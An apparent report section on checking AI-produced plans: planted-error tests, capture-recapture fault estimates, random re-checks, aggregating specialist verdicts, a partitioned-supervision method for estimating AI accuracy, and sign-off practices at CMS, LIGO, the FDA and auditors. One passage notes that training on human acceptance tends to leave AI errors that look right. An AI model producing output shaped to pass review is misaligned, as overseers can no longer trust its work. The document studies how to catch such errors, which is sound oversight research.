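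An earlier round in 2007 had gone less well. One planted signal was a short burst, later known as the Equinox Event and the main subject of a book by the sociologist Harry Collins (reviewed in Physics World's *The ghost in the machine*). The analysts found the burst but neither confirmed nor dismissed it, because they calculated that noise had about a 10% chance of producing something similar somewhere in their searches (*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run*, 2010). The other signal imitated a merger and arrived while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the Livingston detector, so a quality filter removed that stretch of data from the main search. The analysts planned to search the removed stretches later, but the details of the planted signal came out first, according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO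 and Virgo* (2010).

So the collaborations confidently identified only one of these four planted signals before learning the answer. One in four is almost useless as an estimate of the detection rate, because its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%. To measure how often their programs find a signal, Abadie and colleagues instead added many simulated signals to the recorded data and calculated the share the programs recovered. An organiser can copy both practices by planting many small errors to measure the detection rate, and one serious error to see whether the people who find it report it and whether anyone then stops the sign-off.

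Katsavounidis says such drills take up people's time and delay publications, and warns that analysts may work less eagerly on a signal that could be fake. The suggested remedy is to limit drills to a short period fixed in advance and to reveal the answer quickly. But Kanner and Weinstein think the uncertainty made people more careful, because enthusiasts and sceptics both had a reason to doubt their first reaction. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, the physicists first made sure nobody had planted it, then reused the checklist from 2010.

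### Making planted errors hard enough

Recent tests of AI reviewers show that the results depend heavily on which errors are chosen. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too basic to distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. For the final set of 100, Litvak also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measurement. The best of eleven AI set-ups found 71 of the errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions.

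If the eleven set-ups had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven deletions they all missed are therefore a shared failure, and they match the most dangerous gap in a claim map, a missing claim. The best set-up found 71 errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers by severity. Almost every system did better as the errors became more blatant, and the strongest found 57–73% of the subtle ones. An organiser who plants only blatant errors will therefore overestimate the detection rate for the errors that matter.

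The reviewers in both tests were AI systems, and human specialists may miss different things. Qazi and colleagues' trial put deliberate errors into ChatGPT's advice to physicians, but it measured the physicians' diagnoses and not how many of the errors they noticed, so it gives no detection rate. The organiser should measure the detection rate of the people who will do the check.

An AI system's own errors may be harder to find than any the organiser invents. Developers train models on whether people and automatic tests accept the output, and a model often revises its draft before anyone sees it. Both processes tend to remove the obvious mistakes first and leave the ones that look right. The organiser's invented errors have not been filtered in this way.

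The best errors to plant are real ones that earlier reviewers missed. For example, someone testing the reviewers of another port could plant lines that look equivalent to the original but behave differently, like those behind most of Bun's regressions. If there is no record of missed errors, the organiser can collect candidates from several models and keep those that a trial reader overlooks. These may be harder to spot than the real errors, but overestimating how many errors reviewers missed only leads to some extra checking.

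Some of the planted errors should lie at boundaries, where each section looks right to the specialist who knows it:

| Boundary in the malaria plan | Planted error | Why one specialist could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and toxicology | The chemistry section gives the 0.1% as a share of the whole packet instead of the tablet | The chemist sees a correct measurement, and the toxicologist sees the expected number |
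| Toxicology and statistics | The toxicology section warns of a side effect in one child in 3,000, but the trial still has only 3,000 children | The trial is large enough for the one-in-1,000 effect named in the statistics section, but has a 37% chance of including no case of the rarer one |
| Manufacturing and economics | The price assumes ten million tablets a year, and the factory can make four million | Both figures are reasonable on their own |

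The organiser should then calculate the detection rate separately for each group. Suppose ten of the 20 planted errors were at boundaries, and the reviewers found six of those and nine of the other ten. Suppose three of the nine real faults they found were also at boundaries. The estimate is then 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 real faults at boundaries and 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 7, elsewhere. The total is still about 12, but an estimated two of the roughly three remaining faults are at boundaries, so that is where to look again. This result is only suggestive, because with ten planted errors per group, rates of 60% and 90% could easily differ by chance.

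### Overlap between reviewers

An organiser can also estimate the number of remaining faults without planting any. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching another batch. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of the whole population. This method, called *capture-recapture*, can be applied to a review by treating each list of faults as a catch.

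Suppose two teams, each with a specialist from every field, separately check another draft of the malaria plan. One finds 12 faults, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find half of all faults, and its own ten should be half of the total:

total faults ≈ (first list × second list) ÷ faults on both lists = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

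Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain.

The formula works if both teams check the same version, work independently, and find no fault harder to spot than any other, though one team may be better than the other overall. Teams that talk to each other will have more faults in common, which makes the estimate too low. Specialisation makes it too high. If a chemist and a toxicologist each list ten faults from the whole plan and have only one in common, the formula gives 100, because they were looking for different things. Somebody must also decide which entries describe the same fault, since two descriptions of one fault can be mistaken for two faults.

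In practice, some faults are much easier to find than others, and both teams find the easy ones. Suppose the draft has 30 faults, each team finds 15, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated reviewers, about 11 faults will be on both lists. The estimate is then about 20 faults, of which the teams have found 19. They will believe that one or two remain, when 11 do. If the draft also contained ten faults that neither team could ever find, the three numbers used in the estimate would stay the same.

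Briand and colleagues tested how serious this is using inspections at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Six to eight software professionals had separately read each of eight requirements documents, which contained 15 to 29 known faults. The researchers grouped the readers into hundreds of virtual teams and compared six versions of the capture-recapture estimate with the true number of faults. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough to be useful. The best version for three readers was typically 27% too low. Another was closer on average but occasionally far too high, and three readers' lists once produced an estimate 15 times the true number.

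For four or more readers, they recommend the *jackknife* estimate, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k readers, it is

total faults ≈ faults found + (k − 1)/k × faults that only one reader found

If four readers find 16 faults, eight of which appear on only one reader's list, the estimated total is 16 + ¾ × 8 = 22. The idea is that when many faults were found by only one reader, there are probably others that nobody found.

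Two readers may still be enough to decide whether a second review is worthwhile. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001), in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*, simulated code inspections and found that an estimate that allows for readers of different ability leads to better decisions than never repeating an inspection, though that is a weak baseline. Asking the readers how much they found may work as well, since Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own guesses were right on average.

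The count treated as the true number of faults in the NASA documents also included only known faults, so the estimates may have been further off than they seemed. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, called for tests on natural faults before anyone relied on the method in real projects. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that the field lacked practical experience.

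With AI reviewers, it is easy to mistake dependent lists for independent ones. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, the researchers labelled 86, and 62 were in both groups. The formula gives an estimate of about 105 substantive mistakes from these figures. But the checker and the researchers were both labelling mistakes the checker had already found, so neither count could include one it had missed. In the same study, the checker found 60% of 90 deliberately planted mistakes. If real mistakes were equally hard to find, the 60 papers contained about 440 (263 ÷ 0.6), and the checker missed about 175.

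### Random re-checks

Neither method so far says much about claims that reviewers approved without a second thought. For those, the organiser can draw claims at random after the review and have fresh specialists redo each one from the raw evidence. Suppose the whole malaria plan makes 1,000 claims, large and small, and the specialists re-check 59 without finding an error. If a share p of all claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones would be

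(1 − p)^59

which is just under 5% when p is 5%. The organiser can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the claims are wrong. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of claims re-checked. If one of the 59 turns out to be wrong, the limit rises to about 7.8%.

The draw must be random, and the original reviewers must not know in advance which claims it will include, or they will check those more carefully. The re-checkers also miss errors. If they find only 80% of them, the limit rises from 5% to about 6.3%, and it takes 74 clean re-checks to bring it back to 5%. Gravitational-wave physicists make the same correction when a search finds nothing. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* gives the highest burst rate compatible with an empty search as 2.3 ÷ (detection rate × observing time), using 2.3 instead of 3 because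 the limit is set at 90% confidence, not 95%. The re-checkers' detection rate can be estimated by planting errors and counting how many they find.

This method suits a long stream of outputs in which each error does limited harm. Bun's automated account had 2,475 proposed changes waiting at the end of July. If the team had thoroughly re-checked 59 of them, chosen at random, and found no faults, it could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 124 (5%) of the changes were faulty, and decided whether that was tolerable. A queue ten times as long would need hardly any more checks to establish the same percentage. If the error rate is too high, the team can change the process before the next batch arrives.

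The same result is of little use for a single plan that one error can ruin. A limit of 5% allows up to 50 wrong claims among the malaria plan's 1,000, and any of them could be critical. Sampling only from the 120 critical claims doesn't solve this. If exactly one of them is false, the organiser would have to draw 114 at random to have a 95% chance of including it, and might as well re-check all 120.

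When there is only one plan and time is limited, most re-checks should go to the riskiest claims. A few re-checks of randomly chosen claims are still worth doing, because they can reveal a kind of error that nobody suspected. Any error a re-check finds has already survived a full review, so it is a good one to plant in the next plan to test its reviewers.

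## Combining partial verdicts into one

Suppose each of the malaria plan's five specialists reports being 90% sure that their part is sound. The plan works only if all five parts are sound, so if the specialists' errors are independent, the chance that it works is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The most common mistake at this stage is to conclude that the chance is about 90%. For the whole plan to reach 90%, each specialist would have to be about 98% sure, and be right that often.

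### What each verdict takes for granted

The true figure may differ from 59% because faults in different parts can be related. If the five parts can only fail together, the chance that the plan is sound stays at 90%. If no two can fail at once, it falls to 50%. When faults in different claims tend to occur together, fewer plans are unsound, but shared errors make a second review of the same claim less useful.

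For example, all five parts might depend on a factory being able to make the drug by the process the plan describes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it can't, in which case every part fails. If each specialist is still 90% sure of their part overall, and their other doubts are independent, the chance that the plan is sound is 0.95 × (0.90 ÷ 0.95)^5, or about 72%.

To do this calculation, the organiser needs to know what each specialist took for granted. Suppose the chemist is 90% sure that the tablet is pure enough, and the toxicologist is "90% sure that the tablet won't harm a child". If the toxicologist took the chemist's purity figure as given, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. But if the toxicologist's only doubt was whether to believe the purity figure, the chance is 90%, and multiplying would count the same doubt twice. The toxicologist should therefore write "90%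 sure, if the tablet contains less than 0.1% of the by-product". The organiser can then multiply the two confidence levels, and will know which verdict to reopen if the purity figure changes.

### When a majority contradicts itself

Several reviewers may also judge the same claims and disagree. Suppose three people review two claims about the tablet, which is safe only if both are true:

| Reviewer | The tablet contains less than 0.1% of the by-product | That amount is harmless | The tablet is safe |
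|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects what follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) illustrates it with a committee on air pollution and explains why a cleverer voting rule would not remove the problem. List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for claims linked in this way, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group verdicts if it counts every member equally, decides each claim only from the verdicts on that claim, treats all claims alike, and works for every combination of consistent individual opinions.

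The organiser therefore has to give something up. They can hold a vote only on the conclusion, which would reject the tablet, or hold votes on the claims and derive the conclusion from the results, which would accept it. List calls the second option the premise-based procedure, because a premise is a claim that supports a conclusion.

Voting on the conclusion and voting on each claim tend to produce different mistakes. Suppose 15 reviewers each judge any single claim correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another. If both claims are true, each reviewer accepts both only 36% of the time, so a vote on the conclusion approves the safe tablet only about 13% of the time. Separate votes on the claims approve it about 62% of the time. If one of the claims is false, a vote on the conclusion wrongly approves the tablet about 1% of the time, compared with 17% for separate votes on the claims.

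That may favour voting on the conclusion, since approving a harmful drug is worse than delaying a good one, but reviewers can reject a plan for the wrong reason. When one of the two claims is false, a single reviewer in this example rejects the tablet 76% of the time but judges both claims correctly only 36% of the time. Many of the rejections would send the developers to fix a part that was fine. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, showed that voting on the claims is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised their model and also favoured voting on the claims when the reasons have to be right.

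The reasons matter to an organiser who has to get a plan corrected as well as judged. The reviewers should vote on the claims, but the organiser can still ask them about the conclusion afterwards. If most of them reject a plan whose claims have all passed, they may have noticed something missing from the claim map, and the organiser should find out what before anyone signs.

### Letting only the specialists vote

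In the examples so far, every reviewer has voted on every claim, so the chemist's opinion on prices counted as much as the economist's. List's *distributed premise-based procedure* avoids this by dividing the reviewers into subgroups, each of which votes only on the claim it knows about. The group's verdict on the conclusion then follows from the subgroups' verdicts.

A majority of three people cancels out fewer individual mistakes than a majority of 15, so specialists have to be more accurate to make up for their smaller numbers. Suppose a plan depends on five claims, all of them true, and 15 people are available to review it. If all 15 judge every claim with 60% accuracy, the majority is right about a given claim 79% of the time and about all five 30% of the time (0.79^5). If three specialists with 90% accuracy judge each claim instead, their majority is right about a given claim 97% of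 the time and about all five 87% of the time. With only one such specialist per claim, all five judgments would be right 59% of the time.

Specialists can be much less accurate than that and still make the division worthwhile. In this example, three people with about 70% accuracy would match the 15 generalists. List calculates similar thresholds for larger groups. If 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split into two groups, specialising has to raise their accuracy above 64% for them to do better than before. With 52 people in four groups, it has to rise above 69%. The threshold is higher when people are already good at judging everything, so four groups that start at 75% have to exceed 91%.

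An organiser could also keep everyone's vote but give better reviewers more weight. List cites a result that the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability r is proportional to log(r ÷ (1 − r)). By this formula, one specialist with 90% accuracy counts for about as much as five and a half generalists with 60%. If the other 12 reviewers also voted on each claim with these weights, their 60 extra judgements would raise the chance of getting all five right only from 87% to about 88%, which would hardly be worth their time.

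These figures all assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the three specialists on a claim gave the same answer half the time because they relied on the same textbook, and judged independently the rest of the time, the 87% would fall to about 72%. The procedure also doesn't cover boundary claims, which no single subgroup can judge. The two specialists responsible for a boundary claim have to agree on a verdict, and the organiser should leave the claim open if they can't.

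### Objections to giving specialists the last word

The organiser's choice of specialists can determine the result. In the table of three reviewers, the tablet passes if B judges the purity claim and C judges the harmlessness claim, but both claims fail if they swap. List makes the same point about the choice of premises. A group can reach different conclusions from the same opinions depending on which claims it votes on. An organiser should therefore fix the claim map and the assignments before seeing any verdicts.

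Specialist votes can also produce a conclusion that nobody believes. In *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2008) imagine a committee on climate change. Half of its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed some threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half accepts its own claim and rejects the other half's. If the committee follows its experts on each claim, it has to conclude that there will be warming, which every member rejects. Dietrich and List prove that this conflict can arise whenever the claims are logically connected and at least two people or subgroups each have the final say on one of them, even if a subgroup gets its way only when all its members agree.

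But the unanimous rejection is weaker evidence than it looks, because every member bases it on an opinion about a subject outside their expertise. According to the working-paper version of *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation*, the conflict disappears if members have no opinion on other people's claims or defer to the experts on them. A chemist who has no real basis for judging toxicity should therefore record "cannot judge" rather than guess. If the chemist has a specific reason for doubt, the toxicologists should answer it before they vote.

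Bright, Dang and Heesen (2017), in *A Role for Judgment Aggregation in Coauthoring Scientific Papers*, object to any special rights for experts. They think an expert should have to persuade colleagues, not prevail merely by being the expert. For a jointly written paper, they recommend that the text reflect, on each claim, what a majority of all the authors would accept after as much discussion as they need. If the resulting claims contradict each other, the authors should not publish them as they stand. Voting on claims also requires separating the reasons in a paper from its conclusions, and Bright and colleagues doubt that scientists can always do this.

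A claim map resolves some of that doubt because it shows which claims support which. The objection to expert rights is harder to apply to a check of AI output. Bright and colleagues derive their recommendation from scientists' norms, such as judging a claim regardless of who makes it, and they deliberately leave open which voting rule is most accurate. They also expect some colleagues to defer to the expert. If 14 reviewers defer to one toxicologist, the organiser's 15 votes reflect only one person's evidence. The objection does support making specialists explain their verdicts, so that the others can ask questions even when they can't vote.

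### Ruling out answers instead of giving them

List's procedure needs specialists who can tell whether a claim is true. The method in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, by Ren Yin, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, needs only specialists who can rule out an answer, like the cardiologist who could exclude a heart condition without knowing the diagnosis.

The method uses multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. For a medical question, the options could be a heart condition, a cancer, an infection and a nervous disorder. The organiser picks one of the four specialists at random and asks only whether their option is correct. If the cardiologist says yes, the organiser knows the right answer. If the cardiologist says no, the organiser rules out the heart condition. Because the choice of specialist is random, each wrong option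 is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

The organiser then counts how often the AI system's answer avoids the ruled-out option. Call this share q, and let A be the system's unknown accuracy. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so it coincides with the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1) and avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

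q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q = 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A ruled-out option contains less information than a right answer, so the organiser needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate, the number has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (K − 2)/A

With K = 4 and A = 0.7, the factor is about 3.86, so it takes about 386 ruled-out options to match 100 right answers. With 100 ruled-out options, the typical error in the estimate is about nine percentage points, compared with 4.6 for 100 right answers. The factor grows quickly as the number of options rises and the system's accuracy falls, reaching 71 at 16 options and 20% accuracy.

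Yin and colleagues first tried the method on ordinary benchmarks, whose answers are known. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 78.0% of nearly 9,800 ten-option questions. Estimates of this score from 300 ruled-out options averaged 77.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With enough ruled-out options to match the precision of 300 right answers, the average was 75.7% and the standard deviation was about two points.

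In the medical test, a model sorted abstracts of medical papers by type of disease. Its estimated accuracy was 70.4% using known answers, 68.8% using ruled-out options, and 69.7% using an average of the two weighted toward the more precise estimate. The weighted average varied the least of the three.

In finance, the model had to assign Japanese companies' financial reports to one of 16 industries, a task that might be split among analysts who each know one industry. The full set had only 496 reports, and the method did badly. Ruled-out options put the model's accuracy at 10.8%, with an estimated standard deviation of 16.5 points, while known answers put it at 19.4%. On an extended set of 3,269 reports, ruled-out options gave 26.6% and known answers 21.7%, and the weighted average of the two was 22.6%.

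No doctors or analysts took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out options from the known answers, so their simulated specialists, unlike real ones, never made a mistake. In the four-option example, if the specialist responsible for the right answer rejected it 10% of the time, the estimate would fall from 70% to about 64%.

The last experiments used ruled-out options to improve AI systems. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, search for a good way to arrange several calls to a language model, for example by having it list key facts before it answers. They normally score each arrangement by how often its answers are correct, but Yin and colleagues had them use ruled-out options instead. The search used about 100 questions, and the chosen arrangement was tested on separate ones. On difficult science questions, both programs' best arrangements scored 47.2%. On mathematics,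 ADAS reached 88.1% and AFlow 86.8%, and on the medical abstracts they reached 67.8% and 68.9%. These scores were higher than those of a range of hand-designed arrangements.

These results are also the better of two versions, since Yin and colleagues ran each search with both the raw share q and the accuracy calculated from it. The choice mattered most for ADAS. On the medical abstracts, it scored 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the calculated accuracy, but on the science questions it scored higher with q (47.2%) than with the calculated accuracy (42.4%). Yin and colleagues attribute this to the calculation, which magnifies random errors. But the calculation can't change which of two arrangements scores higher on the same questions, so the differences must come from how the programs use the scores or from chance. The experiments show that ruled-out options can guide a search, but they don't show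 which version to use.

### Why a long plan is different

The formula for A needs each question to have exactly one right answer among K options. Checking a malaria plan doesn't meet this condition, because the plan may have no faults or several. When the cardiologist rules out a heart condition, the answer must be among the remaining options, but when the chemist finds no fault in the chemistry, we still don't know whether the plan has a fault elsewhere.

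Yin and colleagues accept that the method may not suit open-ended problems, but suggest that some can be turned into multiple-choice questions. Their example is a software bug of unknown origin, where the engineers responsible for each component can rule out their own. This works well once people know that a bug exists. If every engineer truthfully rules out their component, the bug must lie in how the components fit together. Before anyone has seen a failure, the same answers could equally mean that there is no bug.

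An organiser can still use the method before the check starts. If the AI system answers several hundred multiple-choice questions that cross the plan's five specialties, the specialists can estimate how often it is wrong without anyone knowing all the answers. An error rate of 30% would suggest that the 5% assumed for the malaria plan is too low. The comparison would be rough because test questions differ from claims in a plan.

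### Recording dissent and "cannot judge"

People often collect final verdicts by sending round a finished report and asking for objections by Friday. Suppose 15 reviewers get such a message, four approve, one objects and ten don't reply. If the organiser counts silence as approval, the plan passes by 14 to one, although two thirds of those votes may come from people who never opened the file. To avoid this, the organiser can ask every reviewer to choose one of these entries for each claim they were given:

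| Entry | What the reviewer adds | How the organiser counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence, and any condition the verdict depends on | As approval, for as long as the condition holds |
| Found no error | How they looked and for how long | As a search, not as proof that the claim is true |
| Reject | The fault, or what evidence is missing | As an open objection that someone must answer |
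| Cannot judge | The knowledge or data they would need | As no verdict |
| No reply | Nothing | As no verdict, and the organiser asks again |

The *Initial Assessment* by the Cryptography Incident Review Group keeps some of these entries separate. It reports that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks on lattices without special structure, and separately that the group views this as meaningful evidence of their security. The group also asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without those details, a failed search is weak evidence, as is a reviewer's report of finding no error. But the statement does not record which members checked which result, or whether anyone disagreed or felt unable to judge. These omissions are understandable in a short public notice written within two weeks, but a person who had to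 sign for the result would need this information.

Large physics collaborations let members show dissent by taking their names off a paper. Bright and colleagues describe a case from 2008, when the CDF experiment at Fermilab reported an unexplained excess of muons that some people took as a sign of new physics. Nearly a third of the experiment's roughly 600 scientists refused to sign. Readers could see that many members had doubts, but not which claims they doubted or why. The organiser of a check should attach each objection to the claim it disputes on the map and keep it there after a vote, along with any reply.

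A recorded objection is useful even when the majority is probably right. Suppose three specialists, each 90% accurate and making mistakes independently, judge a claim that has a 5% chance of being false. If all three approve it, the chance that it is false falls to about 0.007%. If one dissents, the chance is about 0.6%, some 80 times as high. Recording both results simply as "approved" loses that difference. *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* examines a version of voting on the claims that takes the size of each majority into account. A simpler method is to accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones back for another look. With these three specialists, about 27% of claims would go back. If the dissenter has pointed to a specific error, the others should check it before they vote again.

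The final calculation also has to include "cannot judge" verdicts. If specialists check all 120 of the malaria plan's critical claims once, the chance that no false claim remains is about 30%. If the only entry for ten of those claims is "cannot judge", those ten keep their original 5% chance of being false, and the chance that no false claim remains drops to 0.99^110 × 0.95^10, or about 20%. The organiser can look for reviewers who can judge the ten claims, or give the lower figure and the list of unchecked claims to whoever decides whether to sign.

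## Running the review committees and signing for the whole

Whoever signs for the malaria plan will not have checked most of it and has to rely on the specialists' recorded verdicts. The signature means little unless people with relevant doubts had a real chance to raise them and the signatory knows what they are promising. Physicists have a well-practised procedure for collecting doubts, and drug regulators, auditors and medical journals have each worked out what a signatory should promise.

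### How a CMS paper gets approved

A small team does each analysis at CMS, but all of the roughly 3,000 members sign the paper. CMS described its review process in 2011, and Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition* describes the same process, with small differences, as it ran in the summer of 2016.

The team first proposes its analysis to the conveners, who run the working group for that subject. The conveners can reject the proposal, and they later decide when the work is ready for review. Besides a short public summary, the team writes a longer internal note with the technical details, so readers can question choices that a published paper would leave out.

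The team then has to leave the analysis and its documents unchanged for a week, so everyone reads the same version. This was awkward in 2016, because the collider was producing data faster than expected. On the freeze date, only about a third of the data the teams would eventually show was ready. Reviewers judged the methods on partial data, and the teams planned to add the rest after approval.

After the freeze, the team presents its work to the working group and takes questions. The group's members do similar measurements, so they are likely to notice a neglected source of background or a correction that failed when they tried it themselves. The discussion can get heated, and the analysis goes no further until the group "pre-approves" it.

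A committee of about three members, independent of the team, then takes over. They know enough about the subject to evaluate the work, but nobody expects them to reproduce it. In 2016 they had at least two weeks to read the documents and question the team, and they could hold up the analysis until they were satisfied. Because they follow the whole argument, they can notice a missing cross-check that each specialist assumed someone else had done. The team then presents again after another freeze, often to a wider audience, and explains what has changed. (In 2011, the committee started before the first presentation, and the second freeze lasted two weeks.)

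In 2016 these stages took at least four weeks, after which a team could show its result at a conference. Before CMS publishes a paper, every member also gets a message inviting comments on the draft. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment’s 1000th paper* describes how this helped Hannsjörg Weber and his colleagues, who had made the first observation of a rare process that produces three heavy particles at once. They had tried to predict every criticism, and they quickly answered their review committee's questions. Comments from physicists outside their specialty then made them realise that the results could be misinterpreted in a way they had not considered. They reworked the paper, which went through another month of review. The whole review took four months.

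Specialists may have missed the problem because they already knew the right interpretation and read it into the text. An organiser can test for this by asking someone who will use the malaria plan, such as a health ministry official, to say in their own words what it promises.

In the final reading, the authors, the review committee and others go through the entire paper to make it clear and consistent in style. The publications committee must then approve the paper before it goes to a journal. Most papers go through the journal's own review without major changes.

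### Whether such reviews are worth the time

Tommaso Dorigo, who worked on both CMS and the older CDF experiment, thinks a lot of this time is wasted. He estimated on Science 2.0, in the collider's early years, that only 20% of the questions at internal meetings were constructive and that the rest were meaningless, pedantic or meant to make the speaker feel inferior. Comments on a draft could run longer than the draft, and the authors had to answer every one before a second round began. He believed large collaborations might produce at least 20% more science if they dropped the collaboration-wide review and held the main authors responsible for their drafts.

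Boaz Klima, who chaired the CMS publications committee, told Symmetry that a mistake would jeopardise the reputations of thousands of scientists. That explains why members want a say, but it doesn't show that their comments find mistakes. Weber's paper is better evidence, although it is one case and the problem was how people might read the result, not the result itself. Dorigo's 20% is a guess, and neither he nor Klima says how many drafts a wide review changed in substance.

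Much of Dorigo's complaint is about wording, such as whether to write "center" or "centre". An organiser can keep the wide review and avoid most of that work by asking each commenter to name the claim their comment puts in doubt. The authors must answer the comments that name one, and an editor can handle or ignore the rest. Dorigo also concedes that the process is extremely democratic, because a doctoral student's comment may count for as much as a professor's. That is worth keeping, since junior people often know the details best.

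### The committee for the first gravitational wave

CMS has taken more than a thousand papers through its procedure. LIGO and Virgo set up a special committee for one claim, their first detection of a gravitational wave. The wave arrived on 14 September 2015, five years after they had rehearsed with a planted signal. *Report of the Detection Committee* (Whitcomb, 2016) gave the committee's verdict on 18 January 2016.

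The leaders of the two collaborations asked the committee's 15 members to challenge the claim with questions that sceptical scientists might ask, and to see their role as "somewhat adversarial". These included whether anyone had checked the software, whether a fault in the instruments could explain the signal, whether the statistics were strong enough, and whether someone could have planted the signal maliciously. The committee could request further checks, but its role was "purely evaluative", and the collaborations would decide whether to publish. So its members could report a weakness without having to decide whether it should stop the announcement.

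The committee started with the detectors, going through a checklist from the group that monitors data quality and questioning the people who had built and run the instruments. After the analysts consolidated their results, the committee examined those and the draft paper. Its answer was a "resounding and unanimous" yes.

The report is most useful as a model for handling what a committee cannot check. Reviews of some of the analysis software had finished late, and some had ended without full agreement from the teams that wrote the software. The committee said it could not evaluate these reviews independently, and relied instead on several separate searches having all found the signal. The searches used the same detector data, so their agreement could not rule out a fault in the detectors, but the committee had examined the detectors separately. Two searches used different methods to estimate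 the chance of a false alarm. The committee advised that the paper use the more cautious figure, less than one false alarm in 200,000 years.

To look for tampering, investigators read login records, compared the detector software with archived copies, and opened electronics boxes at Hanford. Someone might have been able to inject a fake signal into those boxes with just a music player and a few clips. The investigators found no tampering, though the same inspection at Livingston had to wait until the detectors finished their run. They could not rule out a hidden program that altered the data and then erased itself, because the computers did not yet log every program they ran. The committee called this "utterly implausible", partly because it would be technically difficult and partly because it would take a conspiracy among "highly trusted colleagues". The committee thus recorded where the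 group's knowledge depended on trust, as Hardwig argued it did.

The committee recommended delaying the vote by two to four days because it had not seen the ninth draft of the paper, which contained new material. It had read the companion papers only to make sure they agreed with the main one, and had not checked their technical content as a committee.

### What a signature promises

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) splits the review of a drug application among specialists. Under FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*, for example, toxicologists review the animal studies, and chemists and biologists review the manufacturing and how long the drug stays stable. In the malaria plan, nobody had guaranteed that the tablet would survive two years in a hot storeroom. On an FDA team, someone would have been responsible for that claim, but not for the price, because the list includes no economist.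 A cross-discipline team leader, usually a senior medical reviewer, combines the specialists' reviews into one recommendation, and an official with the authority to decide then signs.

FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) sets out how its drug centre makes such decisions. One designated person decides after considering the views of every relevant discipline. The specialists put their opinions and evidence on file even when everyone agrees. The decision-maker writes a memo explaining the decision and how they dealt with any disagreement. A decision-maker who rejects a discipline's view must say why, early enough for its specialists to take the matter to a higher official.

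Specialists can also appeal formally, with a signed statement that nobody may later change or remove. The official who settles the appeal should also sign the decision on the drug. This stops a senior manager from overruling a toxicologist while someone else's name stays on the approval.

Auditors have a similar problem when a company has subsidiaries in many countries and different auditors check some of them. Under *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), issued by the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, the lead auditor is "ultimately responsible" for the audit of the whole group. Lead auditors can have others design and carry out many of the procedures, but they must be personally involved enough throughout the audit to judge whether the main decisions and conclusions were appropriate.

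The standard also covers aggregation risk, its term for small errors adding up. Suppose an error of $10 million would mislead investors, and ten teams each let errors of up to $9 million pass. The total could reach $90 million, so the lead auditor has to set a stricter limit for each part. The malaria plan's organiser likewise asks each of five specialists to be 98% sure when the whole plan needs 90% confidence.

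Before accepting the job, the lead auditor must decide whether enough evidence will probably be available. If the company's managers restrict access so much that the auditor couldn't form an opinion, they must turn the job down, or withdraw if it has already begun. If the law forbids that, they must state in the report that they can't give an opinion. Someone who has to sign for an AI system's plan without seeing its logs should likewise consider refusing, or stating that they can't give an opinion if they aren't allowed to refuse.

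Under the old standard, a subsidiary's auditors were responsible for directing and reviewing the work there, which gave a share of the accountability to the people best placed to improve it. PwC, a large accounting firm, criticised a draft of the revised standard for weakening this arrangement. An organiser can keep its benefit by having each specialist sign for their own claims, in addition to the final signature for the whole.

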